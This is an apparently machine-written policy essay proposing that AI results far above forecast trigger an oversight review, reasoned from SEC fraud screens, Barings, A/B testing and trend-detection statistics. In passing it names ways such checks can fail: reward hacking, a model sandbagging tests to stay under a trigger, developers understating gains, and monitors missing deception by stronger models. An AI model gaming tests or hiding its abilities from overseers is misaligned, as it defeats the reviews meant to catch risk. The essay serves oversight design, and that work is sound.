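# Treating unexpectedly strong performance as a trigger for AI oversight review

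## The proposal and the fraud screens it copies

In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began building software to scan the monthly returns of thousands of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and wealthy people. The programme, called the Aberrational Performance Inquiry, looked for funds whose returns seemed too good or too smooth to be true. SEC staff then tried to find out why the listed funds had such surprising returns, though a listed fund had not necessarily broken any rule.

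A similar rule for artificial intelligence could require someone to look for the reason whenever an AI system performs far better than its developer forecast, or a team using AI suddenly produces several times its usual work, even if nothing else suggests a problem. The SEC's programme already applies such a rule, and some figures on what it has caught are public. The programme grew out of a case in which the warning signs had been visible for years.

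### The Madoff case

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones, until it collapsed in December 2008. *SEC Ups Its Game to Identify Rogue Firms* (2011), a Wall Street Journal article that the blog BATR Daily Business Report reposted, put the size of the fraud at $17.3 billion.

Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist at another investment firm, had warned the SEC about Madoff long before. His submission, preserved in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), offered three possible explanations for Madoff's record. Madoff might be extraordinarily talented or lucky. The returns might be real but come from a process he hadn't advertised, which would itself justify an investigation. Or the fund might be a Ponzi scheme.

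Madoff had not beaten the stock market. By Markopolos's figures, which start in January 1993 and cover 87 months, he had trailed it by about four percentage points a year. The strange thing was how rarely he lost. In August 1998 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 14.58 percent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent. How surprising his record looked depended on the comparison:

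| Measure | Comparison | Comparison's figure | Madoff's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised return | S&P 500 | 19.58% | 15.62% |
| Annualised return | Gateway, a public fund with a similar stated method | 10.27% | 15.62% |
| Losing months out of 87 | S&P 500 | 26 | 3 |
| Annual standard deviation (how widely returns swing) | S&P 500 | 12.88% | 4.32% |

His returns were mediocre compared with the index, though oddly steady. But they were suspiciously high for his strategy, beating a fund that claimed to do roughly the same thing by more than five percentage points a year.

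Madoff's odd record gave Markopolos a reason to check Madoff's explanation for it. Madoff said that he bought a basket of large stocks and hedged it with options, contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell at a set price. Markopolos compared the money in the strategy, between $3 billion and $7 billion or more, with all the call options then outstanding on the relevant index, which covered about $7.9 billion of stock. Even at the low end, Madoff would have made up more than a third of that market. Traders knew that he did not, so his explanation could not be right.

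The SEC did examine Madoff's firm, but it did so poorly. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) concluded that staff had received more than enough detailed complaints to justify a thorough examination. With proper follow-up, they could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992. One congressman counted eight examinations of the firm by the SEC and other regulators over 16 years. An automatic flag would have put Madoff on a list, but examiners had already looked at his firm and missed the fraud, so a trigger is useful only if the review that follows is thorough.

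### What the SEC compared, and what it found

The SEC responded to the Madoff fraud partly by adding expertise and partly by screening funds' performance. At the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's Operations, Activities, Challenges* (March 2011), Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's enforcement director, conceded that staff had lacked places to turn for help with options trading. He also said the SEC was canvassing all hedge funds for aberrational performance and would look for anybody who steadily beat the market indexes by 3 percent.

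That rule would have missed Madoff over the years Markopolos studied, because Madoff's returns trailed the index. The SEC soon disowned the number and said it set no such thresholds. It instead described a looser test of whether a fund's performance fit its stated strategy and other suitable benchmarks. Returns could be suspicious for being too high, too low or inconsistent with the strategy, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Hedge Fund Managers with Unexplained Aberrational Performance*. The software also searched for returns that, like Madoff's, barely moved while markets swung.

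The clearest public account of the method is *Risk Assessment at the U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission* (Lewis, 2012), by Craig Lewis, the SEC's chief economist at the time. Analysts compared each firm with others in the same line of business, then ranked the firms that differed most from their peers. A small staff used the ranking to decide which firms to examine. Even a rough ranking is useful when the staff can examine so few firms. In the 2010 fiscal year, SEC examiners reached only 9 percent of registered investment advisers, and more than a third of advisers had never been examined.

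Robert Kaplan, who co-led the SEC's asset-management enforcement unit with Bruce Karpati, said that once the system flagged a name, the unit's 65 people started looking for an explanation of the numbers. *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct* (2013), written by two Davis Polk lawyers for Financier Worldwide, describes the same step, in which investigators first tried to establish whether the performance had a benign explanation. If they found fraudulent reporting, they checked whether it was a symptom of something else, such as misuse of the fund's assets.

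When the SEC announced its first four actions from the programme in December 2011, Kaplan and Karpati said that most of the returns were "too good to be true", and that in other cases an outlier was "a telltale sign that something else was amiss". ThinkStrategy Capital Management reported a gain of 4.6 percent for one of its funds in 2008, a year in which the average hedge fund fell roughly 19 percent. The SEC alleged that the fund had lost about 90 percent. Investigators also accused the firm of inflating the assets it managed and inventing a management team. Its director, Chetan Kapur, accepted a lifetime ban from the industry without admitting or denying wrongdoing. In another case, against the adviser Solaris, the SEC alleged that the manager had hidden from investors a huge stake in a struggling company that he chaired.

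The screen led to few cases. At the end of 2011 Karpati had a chart with about 100 hedge funds on it. Hamilton (2012), in *Chairman Schapiro Lauds SEC's Use of Aberrational Performance Inquiry*, reported that the four actions of that December had become six by June 2012. In October 2012 the SEC announced a seventh, against Yorkville Advisors, which it accused of overvaluing its holdings. Fourteen months later the Davis Polk lawyers still counted seven. Karpati (2012), in *Enforcement Priorities in the Alternative Space*, said that the enforcement division had brought more than 100 cases against hedge fund managers since 2010, so the screen accounted for at most about 7 percent of them. In March 2018 a federal judge found no evidence of the deceit at the centre of the SEC's complaint against Yorkville, according to the case page for Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Yorkville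 Advisors, LLC et al* (2012).

The screen's hit rate can't be calculated by dividing four by 100, because no public evidence shows that the firms the SEC sued were on Karpati's chart, and Kaplan would not say how many flagged funds became targets of a probe. He said that some funds on the list were "just very good" and that others looked suspicious but didn't give the agency enough to open an investigation. The best evidence that the screen picked up real fraud is a trial run in 2009, when it flagged several funds that the SEC had recently sued and some that it was already investigating. The SEC has not said how many honest funds were flagged in the same run.

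Fund managers objected that the agency was treating success as suspect. Robert Leonard, a lawyer who represented hedge funds, expected "some chilling effect" on managers with outstanding records. In *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do*, the industry consultant Harrington pointed out that aberrational performance is precisely what hedge funds sell. She wrote that managers would now have to aim for returns high enough to please investors and low enough to avoid the regulator. The SEC replied that a flag only opens an inquiry, which an honest manager can answer. That reply is fair but incomplete. An inquiry takes up the manager's time and leads to legal fees even when it ends well, and honest firms were usually advised to build up records and controls in advance, which costs money even if no inquiry follows.

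### Carrying the idea over to AI

A performance trigger is a rule that starts a review when results exceed the forecast by a stated margin. A fixed threshold starts a review when a system reaches a set level of ability, whether or not anyone expected it to. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will complete 50 percent of the tasks in a test, and sets a margin of ten points. The model completes 72 percent, which starts a review under the performance trigger but not under a fixed threshold of 80 percent. The developer revises its forecasts and predicts that the model after that will score 82 percent. It scores 83, which starts a review under the fixed threshold but not under the performance trigger, because the score is only one point above the forecast.

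Financial regulation uses both fixed thresholds and screens on performance. Private fund advisers with less than about $150 million under management may be exempt from registering with the SEC, and so from its routine examinations. This threshold, based on size rather than ability, leaves out the smaller advisers, where Karpati noted that a disproportionate amount of fraud occurs. A screen on returns can in principle flag a small firm with unusual returns, but it will miss fraud that produces ordinary returns, including at large firms.

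Whether a result triggers a review depends on the baseline, meaning the forecast, trend or comparison group it is measured against. Madoff's record looked unremarkable beside the S&P 500 but extraordinary beside Gateway. Similarly, an AI model might match the industry trend yet perform far better than its developer's earlier models would suggest.

Unexpectedly strong performance in AI takes two forms. A capability jump is a rise in an AI system's abilities to well above its baseline, such as when a model solves a class of problems that its predecessors almost always failed. A productivity jump is a rise in the output of people or organisations using AI, such as when a programming team ships three times as much working software as in the previous quarter. Either can happen without the other. A team may speed up because it has learned to use a model that has not changed in months, and a model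 may become much stronger at something none of its users need. Hedge fund returns are more like a team's output than a model's test score, because they reflect the combined effects of an organisation's people, tools and circumstances.

A review here means any inquiry into why a result was so good, from an hour spent checking a scoring script to months of outside investigation. An audit is a review by people independent of those who produced the result. Madoff told a prospective investor that, for reasons of secrecy, only his brother could audit the fund, which would not be an audit by this definition. Even independent auditors can be misled. The SEC alleged that the manager of another fund in its first four cases, the Millennium Global Emerging Credit Fund, had conspired with outside brokers to supply false prices for two hard-to-value holdings. The false prices fooled the fund's auditor,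 one of the four largest accounting firms. Outside reviewers of an AI system could be misled in the same way if all their data come from the developer.

"Performance trigger" is a descriptive label, not the name of an established proposal in AI policy. The argument below is an analogy with the SEC's programme and doesn't come from a particular advocate's published position, though others may well have suggested the same thing for AI in different words. Parts of some existing AI rules come close to it, but fixed thresholds are more familiar.

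### What a reviewer has to tell apart

Markopolos put three explanations to the SEC. For AI it helps to separate talent from luck, which he had lumped together, and that gives four:

- The measurement is wrong, or something cheated. The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, or the scoring program may have a bug. The model may have engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored instead of doing the task. A team may also have counted its output generously. ThinkStrategy's invented returns belong here.
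- The gain is real. The system is better, or the people using it have become more productive, for the reasons they give. These are the funds that Kaplan called "just very good".
- Conditions changed. The model had more computing power for each question or better software tools around it, or the people using it were more expert than the last group. The number is accurate, but it does not measure what it appears to measure. Markopolos suspected something similar when he suggested that Madoff's returns might be genuine profits from trading ahead of his brokerage customers.
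- It was chance. Among thousands of funds a few will have long winning streaks by luck, and a developer that runs hundreds of tests on every model should expect a few freak scores.

These causes can combine. A model may be better than its predecessor, run with twice the computing power, and have been trained on a tenth of the test questions. The reviewer then has to work out how much of the jump each cause explains, which is harder than picking one.

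Overseers should respond differently to each explanation. If a bug caused the result, the score needs to be corrected. Reward hacking also requires a corrected score, along with a closer look at how the developer trained the system, because a model that games one test may game others. If the gain is real, the safeguards chosen for a weaker system may no longer be enough. If extra computing power explains the result, overseers need to know who else can buy that much. If the result was due to chance, they should repeat the test and usually need to do nothing more.

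### The argument in four premises

The case for a performance trigger can now be put in order:

1. Overseers can measure surprise. They can state a baseline in advance and say how far above it a result lies.
2. A surprising result points to something overseers need to know, whether that is a fault, a cheat or a real gain that bears on safety.
3. Reviews cost less than they save, even after counting the false alarms, meaning reviews that find nothing overseers needed to know.
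4. The trigger does not teach people or AI systems to hide gains.

Therefore, when a capability jump or a productivity jump exceeds its baseline by a stated margin, a review should follow.

The SEC's experience supports some of these claims better than others. On measurement, the agency had about the best conditions a regulator could have, with a single number per fund per month and thousands of similar funds to compare, yet it still backed away from a published margin. AI developers report scores on many tests, and the tests keep changing. There is more support for the claim that surprise is informative, because the returns the SEC flagged led investigators to hidden conflicts of interest and invented staff as well as to false returns.

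There is almost no public information about cost, since the agency never disclosed how many flagged funds it looked into. Lewis argued that missing a dangerous firm can do more harm than troubling a safe one, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms but doesn't establish how many.

Both the funds and the regulator recognized that firms might try to evade the screen. Harrington expected managers to aim below the level that draws attention. Lewis accepted that a firm could try to imitate the statistical pattern the regulator checks for, though he thought this would grow harder for a firm that was doing badly and still had to attract investors. Unlike a failing fund, an AI developer with a strong result could understate it slightly, or release the improvement in two steps, and lose little. The AI system might also sandbag, that is, deliberately perform below its ability on a test. This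 risk has no equivalent in hedge fund screening, because a fund's returns have no motives of their own.

### Where AI differs from fraud

An honest fund rarely beats the market by much for long, because competitors copy what works and large sums become hard to invest at the same rate of return. A long run of outsized or unnaturally steady returns is therefore strange, and fraud is among the likelier explanations. AI performance isn't limited in this way. Large, real improvements are common, and developers spend heavily to achieve them. A model that doubles its predecessor's score may have cheated, but it may equally be the result that hundreds of engineers were working towards. Reviewers will also rarely be able to use a hard outside limit to show that a claimed result is impossible, as Markopolos did with his options arithmetic.

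This weakens the inference from "surprisingly good" to "something is wrong", and anyone who is as suspicious of AI results as a fraud investigator is of fund returns will accuse a great many honest developers. The same difference also works in the trigger's favour. When the SEC found that a fund was just very good, the investigation had been a false alarm, whereas confirming that an AI system's unexpected ability is real may be the most important finding a review could make. The AI version of the rule therefore has two purposes, catching false results and giving early notice of true ones, and it may serve one much better than the other. How well it catches false results depends on how often honest work produces a jump of the same size.

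## When a very good result is evidence of a fault

The rate at which honest work produces big jumps matters because of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In its odds form the rule compares two explanations at a time:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (chance of the result under explanation A ÷ chance of the result under explanation B)

The starting odds are the prior and the revised odds are the posterior. The ratio in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours A over B. If it equals one, the result doesn't help decide between them, however surprising it is.

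### A worked example

Suppose a model scores at least three standard deviations above its developer's forecast, where the standard deviation measures how far scores usually stray from forecasts. The numbers here are invented, and the example leaves out changed conditions, such as extra computing power, to keep the arithmetic short. Before seeing the score, an overseer believes that 5 percent of results involve a fault or cheating, 5 percent reflect a real jump and 90 percent are nothing new. A fault or cheating would produce a score this high 30 percent of the time, and a real jump would do so 20 percent of the time. When nothing is new, luck would do so 0.135 percent of the time, which is the share of a normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies at least three standard deviations above its average.

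Before the score is known, nothing new is 18 times as likely as a fault. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 0.135, or about 222, in favor of a fault, so after the score a fault is about 12 times as likely as nothing new. The score is much weaker evidence for a fault over a real jump. The two start out equally likely and the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a fault ends up only 1.5 times as likely. Out of 10,000 results, about 262 would score this high, of which 150 would be faults, 100 would be real jumps and 12 would be nothing new. Given the score, the probability is therefore about 57 percent for a fault, 38 percent for a real jump and 5 percent for nothing new.

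So the surprise is strong evidence that something has happened, but it helps little in telling a fault from a real jump. Which is more likely depends mostly on the priors, as the next table shows. The prior for a fault stays at 5 percent throughout the table, and any change in the prior for a real jump is offset by an equal and opposite change in the prior for "nothing new".

| Prior for a real jump | Posterior: fault or cheating | Posterior: real jump | Posterior: nothing new |
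|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% | 2% |

A real jump in performance becomes the more likely explanation once its prior probability exceeds 7.5 percent. The top row resembles the case of hedge funds, and the bottom row may be closer to that of AI during fast progress.

The low figures in the last column depend on the developer knowing how accurate its forecasts are. If scores vary around the forecasts one and a half times as much as it thinks, the same result is only two standard deviations high, and chance alone would produce a score at least that high about 2.3 percent of the time. Under the 5 percent priors, with everything else unchanged, the probability of "nothing new" rises from 5 percent to 45 percent, making it the most likely explanation.

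### Twyman's law

Companies that run large websites have long experience of results that look too good. They test changes with A/B tests, which show a new version of a page to a random subset of visitors and the old one to the rest. Their analysts often cite Twyman's law, named after the media researcher Tony Twyman. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give it as "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". The law follows from Bayes's rule because bugs and flukes are common on websites and huge real improvements are rare.

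Their main example is a published experiment in which a new page design apparently raised the rate at which visitors became customers by 337 percent. Three of 82 visitors became customers on the old page, and 12 of 75 did on the new one. The result easily passed the usual test of statistical significance. But the experiment was so small that it had only about a 3 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent improvement, which would already be large for a single change. They calculated that even at a company where a third of new ideas work, a significant result from such a weak experiment would be false 63 percent of the time.

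They also showed that, even in well-run tests of adequate size, an apparent win is more likely to be false where fewer ideas succeed. At Microsoft, where about 33 percent of tested ideas succeeded, about 6 percent of apparent wins would be false. On Airbnb's search team, where 8 percent succeeded, 26 percent would be false.

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, has run something very like a performance trigger. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes an automatic alert for experiments that make too much money. The alert usually means there is a serious bug, such as recording each sale twice. In 2012 it went off a few hours into a test of longer advertisement headlines, an idea that had sat in the backlog for more than six months. The gain was real and held up when the team repeated the test. Revenue rose by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the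 United States alone. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change has an effect that big only once every few years.

Ron Kohavi, who worked on such experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, recalled in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (2023) that he had invoked Twyman's law many times, and that "probably 9 out of 10 times" his colleagues found a problem that invalidated the result. This is an estimate from memory, and it covers only results that struck an experienced sceptic as extreme.

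Sometimes a very good result is calculated correctly but measures the wrong thing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported that when a bug made Bing show very poor search results, searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the fault, and reviewers face the same problem with AI systems that game their tests.

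Twyman's law can't be applied to AI unchanged, because AI researchers don't have the record of tiny effects that A/B testers can compare a surprising result with. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, put typical effects in A/B tests below 1 percent and rarely above 2 or 3 percent. After reading that rounding button corners had raised clicks by 55 percent in a test with 919 visits, they ran three tests, each with about two million users or more. The estimated gains were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none statistically significant.

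### Why the best of many scores is too high

A high score can mislead even when nobody has cheated and nothing has broken. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. The chosen option usually turns out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated.

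If three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, the average is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The error shrinks when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction to their simulation, which had understated the problem, Smith and Winkler reported that the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and by 0.07 when they lie three apart.

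An AI developer that trains ten versions of a model and announces the best score should expect that score to fall when someone repeats the test on fresh questions. So should an overseer who looks only at scores high enough to trigger a review.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls high estimates down. When real quality and measurement error both follow normal distributions, and the two are independent, the size of the correction has a simple formula:

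expected error = (score − forecast) × error variance ÷ (error variance + quality variance)

The quality variance describes how far a model's true ability tends to differ from the forecast, and the error variance describes how far a score tends to differ from true ability. Suppose a developer forecasts 50 and the model scores 72. If the standard deviation is 6 points for true ability and 3 for measurement error, the variances are the squares of these, 36 and 9. Error then accounts for a fifth (9/45) of the 22-point excess, or 4.4 points, and the best estimate of the model's ability is 67.6. If the test is noisier, with a standard deviation of 6 points for error, half the excess is probably error and the estimate drops to 61.

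Under these assumptions, error makes up the same share of the excess however high the score is. A score twice as far above the forecast implies twice as much real improvement, so a very high score still indicates real improvement after correcting for error.

### When extreme scores are mostly error

That reassuring result depends on the bell curve's light tails, which make very large values extremely rare. Errors from bugs and leaked test questions don't have to follow that curve. A scoring script that counts some answers twice can add 40 points about as easily as 10. Such errors may have heavy tails, meaning that huge ones are uncommon but still far more common than under a bell curve.

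In another invented example, scores have no upper limit, and true ability varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 points. One percent of tests contain an error of at least 10 points, and each doubling of the error's size halves its frequency. A real gain of 10 points or more has a chance of about 2.3 percent, so it is more than twice as likely as an error that large. A real gain of 20 points or more has a chance of about 1 in 32,000, while an error that large has a chance of 1 in 200, which makes the error roughly 160 times as likely. A score 20 points above the forecast is therefore less believable than one 10 points above it.

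*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a related result about how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to give answers that earn a high reward, usually from a second model trained on people's judgements. That reward is always somewhat wrong, so developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. They hope the model will become more useful without learning to exploit the errors.

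Kwa and colleagues showed that this works if the errors have light tails, and that relaxing the penalty then allows the best models to become as useful as one likes. If the errors have heavy tails, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. They called this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so the concern is about future sources of reward rather than the ones they tested.

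Extreme scores are mostly error only if huge errors are more common than huge real gains. That seems true in tests of button shapes, but it is less clear for AI. A new training method can produce a gain that no forecast allowed for, and many tests cap scores at 100 percent, which limits how large an error can be. A reviewer therefore can't decide whether to believe a jump from its size alone. They also have to know what kinds of error the test allows and how large those errors can get.

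### The profits at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, the head of its futures business in Singapore, had lost £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing out his positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). For more than two years, the bank's managers had believed that he was making large profits for them.

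Leeson's authorised business was arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets. Exchanges in Osaka and Singapore both traded futures on the Nikkei, Japan's main share index. When the prices drifted apart, he was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the same amount of the more expensive one, and reverse both trades once the gap closed. Gains on one side would roughly cancel losses on the other, so the trade carried little risk. It should also have earned little, because any competitor could do the same. In reality he was betting heavily on the direction of Japanese markets and hiding his losses in an account numbered 88888.

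*Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study, sets out figures from the official inquiry:

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million |

The managers noticed the profits. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". His deputy, Andrew Tuckey, recalled asking whether somebody else could do the same thing, which was the right question, but he went on to ask how Barings could protect its position. Davis (1995), writing in The Independent, described managers who believed that Leeson had found a "money machine". They also had a reason to be pleased, because the bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after it had set aside the same amount for bonuses.

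Two of Leeson's superiors said they thought the Singapore office had an edge because it communicated well with other offices and handled many client orders. The inquiry said this explanation showed a poor understanding of the business, because the exchanges were open and competitive. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that in the inquiry's view the profits should have looked "abnormal and questionable" (Hansard, 1995). The Bank of England, which supervised Barings, had relied on the managers' account of why the business was so profitable, and the inquiry considered that reasonable.

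In Bayesian terms, the managers put too high a prior on a large honest profit. A gifted trader can make a fortune by taking risks, but is unlikely to make one by exploiting small price gaps that everyone can see. But Barings doesn't show how often surprising profits conceal a disaster, because the case became famous for its failure. Clarke also conceded that he and the inquiry had the benefit of hindsight.

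### How banks explain their profits

Banks have a routine check for this problem, called profit attribution. Staff independent of the traders calculate how much the positions held at the start of the day should have made, given how prices moved. They add the effect of new trades and fees, then compare the total with the profit the traders report. If the difference exceeds a limit in either direction, they look for the cause. An unexplained gain can come from a wrong price or an unauthorised position, and a hidden position that has made money can later lose far more.

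The expected profit on a trade like Leeson's is simple to calculate. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 matched pairs of contracts, each index point is worth ¥500 per contract, and the price gap between the two exchanges narrows by 10 points. The trade should have earned about ¥5 million. If the trader reports ¥50 million, the other ¥45 million needs an explanation.

Barings' senior managers never had a breakdown of Leeson's arbitrage profit by source. They assumed that most of it came from Nikkei futures, although in 1994 he reported only $7.36 million from those and $37.5 million from futures on Japanese government bonds. Nobody compared his records with the exchange's prices either. On 23 January 1995 he moved 3,000 contracts between his secret account and an arbitrage account at a price of 17,810, then had the books show an average price of 18,815. This created about ¥1.5 billion of false profit,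 and anyone who checked the trade against the exchange's records could have found it. A check that used only Leeson's paperwork would have failed, because he also ran the office that processed his trades, an arrangement the bank's internal auditors had criticised in August 1994.

A reviewer could try to break down an AI result by cause, as one might a bank's profits. Any part the known causes don't explain is either a real improvement or something the reviewer hasn't found yet. The breakdown is harder for an AI result because the causes interact. Extra computing power may help a strong model more than a weak one, so the separate contributions may not add up to the total.

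### If the jump is real

A developer might accept all this and still object that once a gain proves real, there is nothing left to investigate. Barings needed an inquiry because its profits were false, but a model that is simply better than expected is what the developer was trying to build. Delaying it would penalise success. Hedge fund managers made the same complaint against the SEC.

A jump in performance can invalidate earlier safety findings even if it is real. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help, and releases it with light safeguards. That finding depends on the model's weakness, and it may not hold for a successor that is much stronger than anyone planned for. Evidence that a weaker model can catch mistakes or deception in a stronger one's work may also no longer apply once the gap between them has grown.

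The objection is stronger for developers that repeat every safety test on every new model, since they would find the problem without a trigger. Yet even they have to choose the tests and their difficulty in advance, based partly on the forecast that has just failed. A system can also improve between scheduled tests, for instance when someone connects it to better tools. But a jump in a narrow skill such as translating poetry may not affect any safety finding, and then a short check is enough.

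After confirming that the extra revenue was real, Bing's engineers checked whether the longer headlines had driven users away, because a search engine can earn more for a while by filling its pages with advertisements. Measures of user experience had not fallen significantly.

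## Measuring how far a result departs from expectation

Bing can run an automatic alert because its engineers know from thousands of experiments a year how much revenue normally moves. An AI developer has far less evidence, since it may release only a few important models a year, and it expects each one to beat the last. Before overseers can call a result surprising, they need a score that means the same thing for different models, a rule for what score to expect, and some idea of how much scores usually differ from that expectation.

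One of the fullest public attempts to measure such a departure concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model its developer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for cyber defence, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, includes a statistical check on whether Anthropic's models had started to improve faster than before.

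### One score from many tests

A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, is a poor way to track progress for long, because models soon master it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, along with a steepness that describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones:

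expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the steepness is 0.2, a figure invented for illustration, a model five points more capable should score 73 percent and one ten points more capable 88 percent. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but having fewer scores widens its margin of error.

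Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few tests and models link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. The scale has no natural unit, so Anthropic anchors it by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, at 130. To someone outside the company, "six points" means little until converted into something more familiar, such as months of progress.

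### Distance from the trend

The simplest detector is a straight line through past scores. An overseer extends the line to the new model's date and subtracts the score it predicts from the actual one. The difference is called the residual, and a performance trigger could start a review whenever it exceeds a set number of points. This detector is the quickest to catch a single large jump, because one result is enough. Dividing the residual by the slope of the line converts it into time:

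lead in months = 12 × points above the line ÷ points gained per year

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and compared both models with a line through eight earlier ones, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or just under a month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the normal range of error. A trigger with a three-month margin would have started a review of Mythos Preview but not of Opus 4.7.

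The lead depends on which trend line and which measure the overseer uses. An earlier Anthropic fit put progress before Mythos Preview at 15.7 points a year, and at that rate 5.8 points equal about four and a half months of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend, though well within the margin of error. When he instead used the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 was on or close to the trend.

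### Change of slope

A large residual shows that one model is ahead of the trend, but not whether progress has sped up. To test whether it has, an analyst can pick a date, called the breakpoint, and fit one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of two means scores are rising twice as fast. This detector suits a lasting change of pace, but it needs several models after the breakpoint to be reliable.

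Anthropic counted only models that set a new high, each at its best-scoring settings, and tried a breakpoint at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio was lowest, at 1.86, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. It was highest, at 4.3, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, where the pace rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4.

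The range is so wide because the calculation spreads much the same jump over different lengths of time. Suppose that every model up to the breakpoint lies exactly on the old line and only the newest lies above it. Then:

slope ratio = 1 + lead in months ÷ months since the breakpoint

Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so a five-month lead gives a ratio of 3.5. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, so the same lead gives a ratio of 2.1. Anthropic's ratios differ from these because real models don't sit exactly on the line. The high figure of 4.3 comes from two models released two months apart, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

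One model above the trend line also can't show whether the jump was a single step or the start of a faster trend. At the faster pace of 28.8 points a year, scores would rise 7.2 points in the next three months. At the old pace, they would rise 3.4. That 3.8-point difference is within the error margins of the scores Anthropic published that summer, which were four or five points on either side.

Claude Opus 4.8 was on the old trend, as Opus 4.7 had been. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, making it the first Opus model above the trend and statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. Anthropic called the results inconclusive and did not interpret them as a further change of slope. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could still look like a single jump at Mythos, but that adding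 Anthropic's unreleased models showed the pace had changed.

An analyst can compare fitted curves instead of choosing a breakpoint by eye. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several candidate curves to each of four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. This is a better test than drawing two lines through a chart that already seems to bend, but it still needs a fair number of results.

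### Control charts and cumulative sums

Engineers have used control charts since the 1920s to solve a similar problem in factories, detecting when a production line has drifted. The usual chart signals when a single measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its expected value. AI scores are expected to rise, so an overseer would chart the residuals instead of the scores. Like the residual, the chart detects a single large jump most quickly.

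It is slow to catch small, persistent gains. If every result is one standard deviation better than forecast, the chart takes an average of 44 results to signal. A cumulative-sum chart does better by adding up the excesses. Each result is measured in standard deviations above the forecast, and the running total can't fall below zero:

new total = old total + result − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

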